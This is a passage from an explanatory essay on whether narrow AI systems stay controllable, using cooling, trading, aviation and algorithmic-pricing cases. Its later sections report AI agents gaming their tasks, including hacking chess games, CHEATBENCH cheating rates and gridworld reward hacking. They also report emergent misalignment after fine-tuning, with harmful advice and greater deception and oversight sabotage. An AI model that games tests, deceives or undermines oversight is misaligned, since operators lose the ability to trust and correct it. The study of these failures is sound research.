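Luo and colleagues measured the savings by switching between BCOOLER and the conventional controller each day for three months at each site, then comparing hours with similar weather and demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use complex, and it kept to the limits about as often as the conventional controller. The trials took place in milder seasons, and BCOOLER saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high.

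BCOOLER grew out of a system for controlling cooling in Google's data centres, which Google introduced in stages. The 2016 version only made recommendations, according to Gamble and Gao's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). The trade site ITOps Times reported that by 2018 the system controlled the cooling directly, under operators' supervision and with eight safety mechanisms. A local control system verified each action before carrying it out, according to Cooling Post, another trade site. ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* reports that a person could also take over.

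These deployments are encouraging but provide limited evidence that learned control works over many years. The economics survey classifies the BCOOLER trials as two live experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It doesn't classify Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because that would require a public primary source showing that the controller used it.

### Changing the environment that does the judging

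*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied cases where a system's own behaviour changes the data it will receive later. For example, a news site's recommendations may change its readers' interests, whereas the way BCOOLER cools a building doesn't affect the weather.

When a system's predictions change what people do, the effect can be welcome. A good collision alarm makes drivers brake, so the crashes it predicts don't happen. The effect can also be dangerous, as in a medical example that Krueger and colleagues cite. A model predicted that patients with asthma were at lower risk from pneumonia, but their risk was lower only because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the prediction to treat them less, it would have taken away the care that lowered their risk.

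Suppose a news site scores a program by how often it correctly predicts whether a reader will click on sport or politics. The program's only action is to choose which of the two goes at the top of the page. Its predictions are right 90% of the time for half the readers and 50% of the time for the other half, so its overall accuracy is 70%. If the less predictable readers dislike the top stories and leave, its accuracy rises to 90%, even though it predicts no reader's clicks better than before. The site has then lost half its readers, although the program has a fixed objective and only two possible actions.

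Whether a program learns to do this depends partly on whether its training links its current choices to their later effects on readers. An obvious precaution is to set the discount factor to zero, so that only the immediate reward counts. In the heater example, a short horizon removed any reason to lock the controls.

Krueger and colleagues tested this precaution with a simple game. In each round, a program either cooperates or defects. Cooperating loses it half a point in that round but adds a whole point in the next. A program that counts only the current round should always defect, and those with ordinary training almost always did.

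The researchers then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning systems. It trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs now often cooperated, although their reward hadn't changed. Copies that had cooperated earlier were receiving the benefits by the time they were compared, so they were more likely to be kept. Selection therefore favored behavior that brought later benefits, even though each program's own objective ignored them.

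Plain Q-learning with a discount factor of zero also learned to cooperate without population-based training, doing so about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its last action, so when it cooperated, it usually also received the reward for having cooperated before, and it credited that reward to its current action.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing readers a topic increased their interest in it, and readers who liked the top article became more likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but the audience and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The audience typically ended up as a single type of reader. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training caused extra change only above about 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker recommenders couldn't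 exploit their influence.

The researchers also tried moving each program between copies of the environment, so that no program could benefit from changes it had made. This nearly eliminated the problem in most versions of the simple game, but it didn't work for the recommender.

The results show that a routine choice of training method can affect how much a system exploits whatever influence it has. They don't show how easily real people change, because the researchers built the influence on readers into the simulation. The assumptions have some basis in research on people. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that seeing a false news story makes it seem more accurate, and that inflammatory outlets can attract readers with extreme views while driving moderate ones away.

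Measuring the effect on a real platform is harder, because people's interests also change with the news, their friends and their own choices about what to read. A strong test would give randomly chosen users a different feed for months and measure their interests by something other than clicks on that feed, because clicks alone can't show whether the recommender matched their existing interests or changed them.

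This can happen whenever changing the audience raises the recommender's score, even if the recommender has no model of its operator and lacks the general tendency to seek power that Turner and colleagues describe. If the operator then judges the system by its audience's clicks or satisfaction, the system has influenced the evidence the operator uses to check it.

### Can testing and monitoring keep up?

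Some engineers would reply that no product works in a fully known environment. Companies test their products, release them gradually, monitor them and fix what goes wrong, and an operator could do the same with a narrow AI system.

The cooling trials support this view. BCOOLER's engineers found rules that nobody had stated properly, faulty sensors and networks that did not account for their own actions, yet they still saved energy. Google's move from recommendations to direct control is a good example of gradual release. The plasma controller shows that careful variation in a simulator can prepare a system for a real machine. Testing a few levels with the coin somewhere else would easily have revealed even the CoinRun failure.

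These cases had several advantages. BCOOLER's designers wanted to reduce energy use, which a meter measured, and BCOOLER could lower the reading only by using less energy. Problems usually appeared quickly, and a conventional controller was ready to take over. Each run on TCV lasted about a second, and the researchers could study it before starting another.

The cooling trials also relied on each controller's effects fading quickly. Luo and colleagues switched controllers each day and ignored the first two hours so that one controller's effects wouldn't count towards the other's results. The same test would not work for a recommender that changes people's interests, because those changes would last into the next day. Using separate groups of readers would solve that problem, but the operator would still need to measure the right thing for long enough. Chin and colleagues list indicators that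 lag behind events as one of the ways people lose control.

Testing can make this problem worse. If a company tries 20 versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the most accurate ones, it is selecting by hand much as population-based training does automatically. It may be keeping the versions that changed their audience the most. To find out, it would have to follow up with the readers who left, because they no longer count towards the score.

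## Can an operator step in when systems are fast and react to one another?

Monitoring a system helps only if the operator has time to act on what it shows. The cooling program BCOOLER chose new settings every five minutes, so its engineers could usually deal with a fault before it did much harm. A trading program can send thousands of orders while someone is still reading the first warning. Even an operator with plenty of time controls only their own system, and some harms come from how several systems respond to each other. Neither limit depends on how intelligent the systems are.

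### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the program that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

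The program, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them out to be filled. One of its old functions, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's original order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

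In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. On that server, any order for the new scheme would therefore start Power Peg, which could no longer detect when to stop.

| Time | What the software did | What people saw and did |
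|---|---|---|
| 8:01 to 9:30 | An internal system sent staff 97 e-mails about early orders, with the error "Power Peg disabled" | Staff generally didn't read messages of this type, and nobody acted on them |
| 9:30, market opens | The eighth server began sending orders for the same customers over and over | Senior staff saw large holdings building up in one account |
| The next 45 minutes | SMARS sent millions of orders | Technicians looked for the cause while SMARS kept running. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started running Power Peg too |
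| About 10:15 | The orders stopped | Knight was left with billions of dollars of unwanted positions |

The staff noticed the problem almost at once but couldn't identify it. The account also collected unmatched trades from other sources, so they couldn't quickly trace the new ones. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't display limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Nothing stopped SMARS when the account passed its limit. At their average growth rate of about $2.5 million a second, Knight's unwanted positions would have passed $2 million before anyone could react.

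Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to fix SMARS while it was still running by removing the newest code, which would have been sensible if that code had been at fault. Disconnecting SMARS first would have interrupted some customers' trading, but it would have kept the losses from growing while the technicians looked for the problem.

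By the end, SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own.

Simple precautions could have prevented this. The SEC points out that a second technician could have spotted the missed server, and that Knight could have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Automatically blocking orders based on that comparison would have been a basic safeguard. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for SMARS. It agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under the rule that requires brokers to have such controls.

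### A repeated command from one faulty sensor

Stopping a system is much harder when it is part of an aircraft in flight. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs with a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). Albright (2019) explains that the MAX's larger engines made it unstable in some rare conditions. Boeing used MCAS to counter this without requiring additional pilot training.

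MCAS followed a fixed rule of pushing the aircraft's nose down if a sensor showed it too high relative to the oncoming air. On the Lion Air flight the sensor was misaligned, according to Bellamy (2019), and MCAS relied on that sensor alone. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the Indonesian investigators, who describe "repetitive MCAS activations". Pulling the nose back up did not fix the sensor, so the same false reading could trigger MCAS again.

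Boeing followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* notes that the Lion Air crew took longer. They had to handle several alerts at once while talking to air traffic control, and neither the flight manual nor their training had mentioned MCAS, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

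The investigators made 89 findings and did not single out one cause. They also criticised the maintenance records, the training and the official oversight of the design. Boeing later changed how the sensors work with MCAS, as Flightradar24 reported.

In the SMARS and MCAS cases, people failed to intervene in time even though both programs were simple and had no incentive to resist their operators. Neither program was a learning system, so these cases are not evidence about what trained policies do. A programmer could have found the fault in SMARS by reading the code. A fault in a neural network would be harder to diagnose, because no line of code explains a bad decision.

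### The tasks that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation can leave operators unprepared to step in. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, including handling rare and unusual faults. But skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may have become inexperienced by the time it fails, when the job demands more skill than usual.

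The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way.

Watching for faults isn't easy either. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. And if a computer is used because it makes decisions faster and better than people, anyone asked to check those decisions as they are made has what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

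Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly things go wrong and whether the system has a safe way to stop. If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Automatic shutdown would have suited SMARS. An aircraft has to keep flying, so somebody or something must stabilise it. People can do this if they have several minutes to work out what is happening, or if they have practised a response until they can do it without thinking. A failure that takes only seconds needs a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge concludes that if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system.

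An automatic response needs reliable information. MCAS was an automatic response, and on the Lion Air flight it responded to a condition that didn't exist.

Practice helps operators take over, and Bainbridge recommends simulators or a short period of manual control in each shift. But a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of. She adds that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

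### Two pricing programs

Sometimes operators have years to step in and no reason to. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two firms each leave their price to a Q-learning program. As in Frick's later simulation, each program pursues only its own firm's profit, sees both firms' previous prices and can't communicate with the other. The share of customers who buy from firm 1 is

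q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / (e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, a is the quality of the products (here 2), and μ is a measure of how different they are (here 0.25). The 1 at the end represents customers who buy from neither firm. Each unit costs 1 to supply, so firm 1 earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

In the competitive outcome, each firm sets the best price it can given the other's, and both charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22 per period. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34 from each. The programs choose from 15 prices between slightly below the competitive level and slightly above the monopoly level, which gives 225 possible pairs of previous prices and a table of 3,375 values to learn. They start by choosing prices at random and gradually experiment less.

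Calvano and colleagues measure the result by

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per firm after training, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the monopoly profit. A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect monopoly. Over 1,000 runs of the main experiment, Δ averaged 0.85. It stayed between about 0.7 and 0.9 when they varied how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented.

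High profits could mean that the programs had failed to discover that undercutting pays. To check, Calvano and colleagues took trained pairs of programs and forced one program in each pair to cut its price for a single period. When both had settled on 1.78, the most common shared price, a cut to 1.58 led on average to roughly the results below. The profits are calculated from the demand formula.

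| Period | Price of the program that cut | Rival's price | Profit of the program that cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |
| The cut | 1.58 | 1.78 | 0.35 |
| The next period | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.25 |

The firm that cuts its price gains 0.03 in one period and loses 0.07 in the next. Prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the cut left the firm worse off overall. Economists call the rival's response a "punishment", though the word describes only the pattern of prices. They use "collusion" only for high prices that such a pattern sustains.

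Two further tests support this explanation. Programs with no memory of past prices can't respond to a price cut, and their profits stayed close to the competitive level. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, so that later losses counted for much less, Δ fell to 0.16. Adding competitors also weakened the effect but didn't remove it: Δ was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

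Either firm could switch off its program at any moment, but it would lose money by undercutting its rival. The customers have a reason to intervene, but they don't control either program.

### Does it happen outside the simulator?

The most serious objection to these experiments is how long the training takes. Frick puts it at about a million periods in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, which would be 114 years if prices changed once an hour.

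Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before training ends and that firms could train their programs in a simulator first. To test how much of this training would carry over, they paired each trained program with a new rival. Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. So training elsewhere helps, but each pair still has to learn its own way of keeping prices high.

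Newer algorithms learn faster. Frick's programs needed about 50,000 periods to learn, or about six years at one price an hour. That is still a long time for costs, customers and competitors to stay the same, as they do in his simulation. The learned punishments were strong enough to make a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36% of his tests. In the other cases, the best available cut typically gained only hundredths of a percent, so a firm would have little reason to look for it.

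Evidence from real markets doesn't depend on these assumptions. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public list showed which stations used it, so the researchers had to identify likely users from their behaviour, as Clark and Ershov (2023) explain in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They looked for sudden changes in four habits, such as how often a station changed its price and how fast it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as a user if at least two habits changed within four weeks, and about 20% of stations met this test.

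Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. The researchers therefore estimated the effect from how widely each station's brand had adopted it, which depends less on local conditions. Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but did not raise them at stations without local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40%, while Frick, citing the same research, puts it at almost a third. Stations in these areas also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

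This is close to what the simulations would predict. The rise took a couple of years, much less time than it took with Q-learning in the simulated market. But the researchers couldn't examine the software. Competing stations might have bought it from the same supplier, whose program could then coordinate their prices without independent learning. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies involved.

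Research from 2026 suggests that high prices can arise in several ways. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), there is substantial field evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices. The paper cites research in which prices rose for all sellers when only some had faster software. It also notes that most studies of algorithmic collusion cover only two firms, although collusion is harder to sustain with more.

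*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that much simpler programs can reach high prices without any punishment. They estimate demand from past sales with an incorrect model, then set the best price for that estimate. For example, if two shops raise their prices together, neither loses many customers to the other. A program that ignores the rival's price will estimate that customers hardly respond to price, and so raise it further. Customers pay more whether the cause is this kind of mistake or collusion, but a firm that discovers the mistake can profit by correcting it, while a firm that cuts its price under collusion loses.

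### What a competition authority can do

Competition law has mostly targeted explicit agreements. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that a firm that decided on its own to adopt pricing software wouldn't break the law in most jurisdictions, even if high prices followed. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) also describes collusion without an agreement as legal.

Competitors that use the same software supplier raise a different legal question. In 2022 and 2023, plaintiffs filed more than 20 lawsuits in the United States against RealPage, which sells software for setting rents. They claimed that landlords had used the software to coordinate on higher prices.

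An authority can at least test a pricing program. Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts could demand a firm's program and run it in a copy of the market. The authority could then cut a rival's price and see how the program responds. But the results with new rivals suggest that a program that keeps prices high with its usual competitor may behave quite differently with an unfamiliar one, so a good test would need the programs of all the firms in the market.

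An authority could also regulate the learning method. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, some families of algorithms provably settle on competitive prices, while others tend towards higher ones. The paper presents an approach by Hartline and colleagues for regulators who want firms to use the first kind.

### The flash crash

In financial markets, programs can react to one another much faster than any authority can investigate. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply and largely recovered in just over half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by the SEC and the futures regulator.

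At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Each minute, the program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 20,000 contracts traded in one minute, its target for the next would be 1,800. If fast trading programs then doubled the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, the target would rise to 3,600, even though no new investor wanted to buy.

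By 2:45, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Orders to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders hadn't changed how they traded as prices fell. These traders and the slower intermediaries, who also buy and sell within the day, never held more than 6,000 contracts between them. Keeping holdings small is a sensible precaution for each firm, but it meant the group could absorb only a small part of the sale.

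The fund company might have prevented the crash by selling more slowly. But once prices were falling, switching off its program would have removed only part of the selling pressure, and no single trader could have brought back the missing buyers. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that long-term sellers as a group had sold a net 80,000 contracts by 2:45, so the program accounted for less than half of those sales.

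At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, automatically stopped trading for five seconds. Its system does this when the next trades would move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than six index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new starting price. Prices steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to where it had been before the fall. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, after the recovery had begun.

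CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to supply the missing orders. The exchange had an interest in saying so, and one episode can't show what would have happened without the pause. But the timing fits this explanation, which is plausible because the pause let buyers place orders without an immediate risk of trading in a falling market.

The pause covered only the E-mini. Many individual shares and funds kept falling after 2:45, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

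### Circuit breakers and their reach

Regulators responded by extending automatic pauses, known as circuit breakers, to individual shares. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, told the Senate about the first proposal, which would stop trading in an S&P 500 share everywhere for five minutes if its price moved more than 10% in five minutes. In 2012 the SEC approved a stricter system, called "Limit Up-Limit Down" in its *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. It blocks trades outside a band around the recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The band applies to every trader at once, so nobody has to identify whose program is at fault.

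Broader circuit breakers stop all US share trading if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day. The first two thresholds normally bring a 15-minute halt, and the third closes the market for the day. According to Fidelity, these circuit breakers were triggered four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A halt gives people time to think, but it can't restore prices that have fallen for a good reason.

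The exchange can therefore keep control even when every trader has lost it. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that losing control at a lower level needn't mean losing it at a higher one. The exchange could stop the fall in the E-mini because every E-mini trade goes through its system. American shares trade in many places, and a pause in one place would only send orders to the others, so regulators had to set a common rule.

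A competition authority has no equivalent for petrol prices. A sudden fall of 7% is easy to define, but an excessive price isn't, because the competitive price changes with costs. Germany requires stations to publish their prices. That lets the authority watch the whole market, but it also gives every pricing program the information it needs to detect and match a rival's price cut. The authority can't see which software the stations use, and Clark and Ershov recommend that it start by finding out.

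## Does a narrow task stay narrow when a general model performs it?

A chess engine and a language model can both have the objective of winning a game of chess. The engine can only output legal moves, so it can only win by playing. A language model working as an agent (using software tools to do a task) may also be able to read and change files and contact other programs. It could then win by getting advice from an engine or by altering the record of the game. The task is equally narrow in both cases, but the agent's action space is much larger.

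### Winning at chess by other means

In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told language models to win against a strong chess engine. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, often hacked the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. Other language models did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

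*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer agents on ten kinds of task, including board games. In these games, each agent started from a favourable position in chess or Go and had an hour to win. Its prompt described a tournament between AI models to evaluate its playing ability, but the opponent was a conventional game engine. The agent could make moves, take notes, use files and send requests to other programs. The researchers disabled web browsing, general computer commands and delegation to other agents.

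An agent counted as cheating if it tried to get moves from an engine or alter the files that ran the game, even if it failed. Looking through the files didn't count, because the prompt encouraged it.

| Agent | Cheating in board games | Average over all ten kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
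| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

A model's honesty in one narrow task was a poor predictor of its honesty in others. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at board games but cheated in every creative-writing test, while GPT-6 Sol cheated in most board games but never in software engineering.

The prompt did not explicitly forbid help from an engine, so an agent might have interpreted the task as allowing any way of winning. Phan and colleagues reply that a test of playing ability implicitly requires the agent to play without help, just as a job interviewer doesn't have to list every way to cheat.

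The wording of the task still made a large difference. In a separate chess test, the original prompt described the test as measuring the agent's ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms", which no agent could do through its own play. When the researchers changed that one sentence to refer to the agent's chess ability "with other players", cheating fell from 90% to 15% for GPT-6 Astra and from 30% to 0% for Claude Fable 5.1, with 20 games in each condition. An operator can therefore prevent much of the cheating with a better prompt but may also cause it with a careless one, a risk that doesn't arise with a chess engine because it takes no prompt.

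Explicit warnings reduced cheating more in some agents than in others. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompts lowered GPT-6 Astra's average cheating rate over all ten kinds of task from 47% to 3%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 75% to 59%. The software that connects a model to its tools also mattered. When the researchers replaced Muse Spark 1.3's usual software with a general-purpose alternative, its cheating rate in board games rose from 50% to 94%. An operator who has tested a model with one set of software can't assume the results will hold with another.

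### Language models in the gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language models into text versions of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, keeping both the observed score (the reward) and the hidden one (what the designers want). The prompts showed the grid and the possible moves but did not explain the goal. In the boat race, where the designers want completed laps, four models scored as follows:

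| Model | Observed score | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed around the track and came close to the best possible hidden score. GPT-5-mini got stuck moving back and forth over one arrow tile, even though it had noted this in its written reasoning.

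These scores are weak evidence of deliberate reward hacking, because no model had a high observed score and a low hidden one. Some failures occurred because the models hadn't been told the goal. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still less than half of what the Thinking version scored without being told.

Another grid provides clearer evidence. It has a shortcut that crosses a penalty tile. The observed score includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always includes it. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini's observed score averaged 28.1 and its hidden score averaged 13.4.

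In the off-switch grid, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had an excellent hidden score of 41.3 because it didn't avoid interruption. But it had misread the interruption tile as an object to collect. It walked onto the tile, and when the environment shut it down, it concluded that it had picked the object up. The model hadn't understood that it was being switched off, but an operator who saw only the score would have thought that it accepted this.

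Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to maximise the observed reward. Before training, the models did badly on both the observed and hidden scores, with no comparable gap between the two scores. After training, the two largest models scored about 22 on the observed reward in the boat race but near 0 on the hidden one. On the grid with the supervisor, the largest model scored about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden one.

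The trained models could already read the grid well enough to find a nearby reward, and training reinforced that behaviour before they had discovered anything better. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this, and neither a longer record of their own moves nor more precise credit for each move helped. Training did work well on a grid that tested the models with moved obstacles, where the observed score matched what the designers wanted.

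Newer models can start with good behaviour and lose it. With fixed instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sailed the boat the right way and had a hidden score of 20. When Gallego had it revise its own instructions after each round of attempts by reflecting on reward alone, its median hidden score fell to −10. Its visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so the change didn't serve the written objective either. When a monitor also flagged each dangerous move, without explaining the danger, the hidden score stayed at 20 in all three runs. But the monitor relied on the hidden score, which operators outside a gridworld don't have.

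### A narrow lesson with broad effects

An operator can fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on examples of one task. This can also change how the model behaves on unrelated tasks. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Betley and colleagues found in 2025. After fine-tuning on nothing but insecure computer code, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Some answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money or advocated the eradication of humanity.

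The insecure code came from a set of 6,000 programming requests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect from 6,000 examples of bad advice in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. When the model trained on bad car advice was asked for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice in the same fields did not become misaligned. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones, so a quick look through the training data might not reveal the danger.

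The effect also occurs without examples of bad answers. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model by rewarding inaccurate answers in one field, and its behaviour again worsened in others. A fixed objective for one narrow task can therefore change what a general model does outside that task.

Models that had learned to exploit the rewards for real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Further training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment from training on insecure code. An operator would first have to notice the misalignment, though, and tests of the model's coding alone might not reveal it.

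### Why does the effect spread?

One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a persona the model had already learned from its original training text. Wang and colleagues looked for patterns in GPT-4o's internal activity that became stronger after fine-tuning on bad advice, and one of these was a "toxic persona" pattern. Artificially strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

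In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar patterns in four other models. Strengthening a single pattern in an aligned model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation by identifying persona patterns in a model before any harmful fine-tuning.

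Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how closely the original model's internal representation of each test question resembled its representation of the fine-tuning data. The closer the question was to the data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. When they instead prompted a model to play an evil character, harmfulness showed no such relationship with distance.

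The format of the training data mattered too. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, kept the content but weakened the effect by an average of 52.5% across the data they tested. Bad medical advice and insecure code also changed a model's internal activity in almost unrelated directions. Removing the direction linked to insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice made the model worse.

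These results fit better with several overlapping patterns, whose effects depend on the question, than with a single evil persona that every kind of harmful training switches on. On either explanation, the effect of harmful training depends on what the model learned before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. A Go network has learned nothing about villains or medical advice, so training it on bad moves would only make it play badly.

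Predicting where the effect will appear would help operators choose what to test, but measuring it is difficult. Many studies use fewer than ten questions, and the results change with the AI model that judges the answers. Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 test items to compare eight models, each fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in what they did wrong, such as deceiving users or producing abusive content, so an operator who knows only the overall rate doesn't know which of these to guard against.

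### Can a general model be made narrow?

If broad knowledge is part of the problem, an operator could try to remove it. Pruning deletes parts of a network that the task doesn't need. Distillation trains a smaller network to imitate the larger one's outputs on the task. Unlearning trains a network to lose particular abilities. The operator could also train a narrow network from scratch, using only data for its task.

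Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, show why training from scratch can fail. They trained networks to tell whether certain positions in a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd or even number of 1s. The hard problem covered 16 positions, which they divided into four easy problems of four positions each. 27 of 40 networks learned the hard problem when training included the easy ones, but none of 40 did when they trained on the hard problem alone, even after two billion examples.

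Some narrow skills may therefore depend on broader training. But Michaud and colleagues describe their task as fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't have to learn from a broad collection of text. AlphaZero didn't need broader training either, since it learned Go from Go alone.

Pruning can remove one skill and leave another intact only if the two use different parts of the network. In another of their toy experiments, Michaud and colleagues pruned networks to keep one skill and lose another. They could often restore some of the unwanted skill with a little retraining, so pruning had not fully removed it. When they first trained the network with a penalty that pushed whole groups of connections towards zero, the unwanted skill disappeared and they couldn't recover it.

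They also specialised a small language model in Python code. Pruning and then retraining the model took less data than distillation or training from scratch to reach the same performance at a given size. But the retrained model performed about as well when they had pruned random parts as when they had pruned the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. This suggests that the model had no separate section for Python that they could keep. They did not test what else the pruned model could still do.

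Other work shows that a lot can remain. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, removed 25% of the parameters of Llama3-8B to specialise it in tasks such as summarising Korean legal texts. On three such tasks, the pruned models kept between 83% and 94% of the original performance. They also kept much of their general ability:

| Test of general ability | Original Llama3-8B | After pruning |
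|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 70.7 | 62.4 |
| School mathematics | 58.3 | 37.0 |
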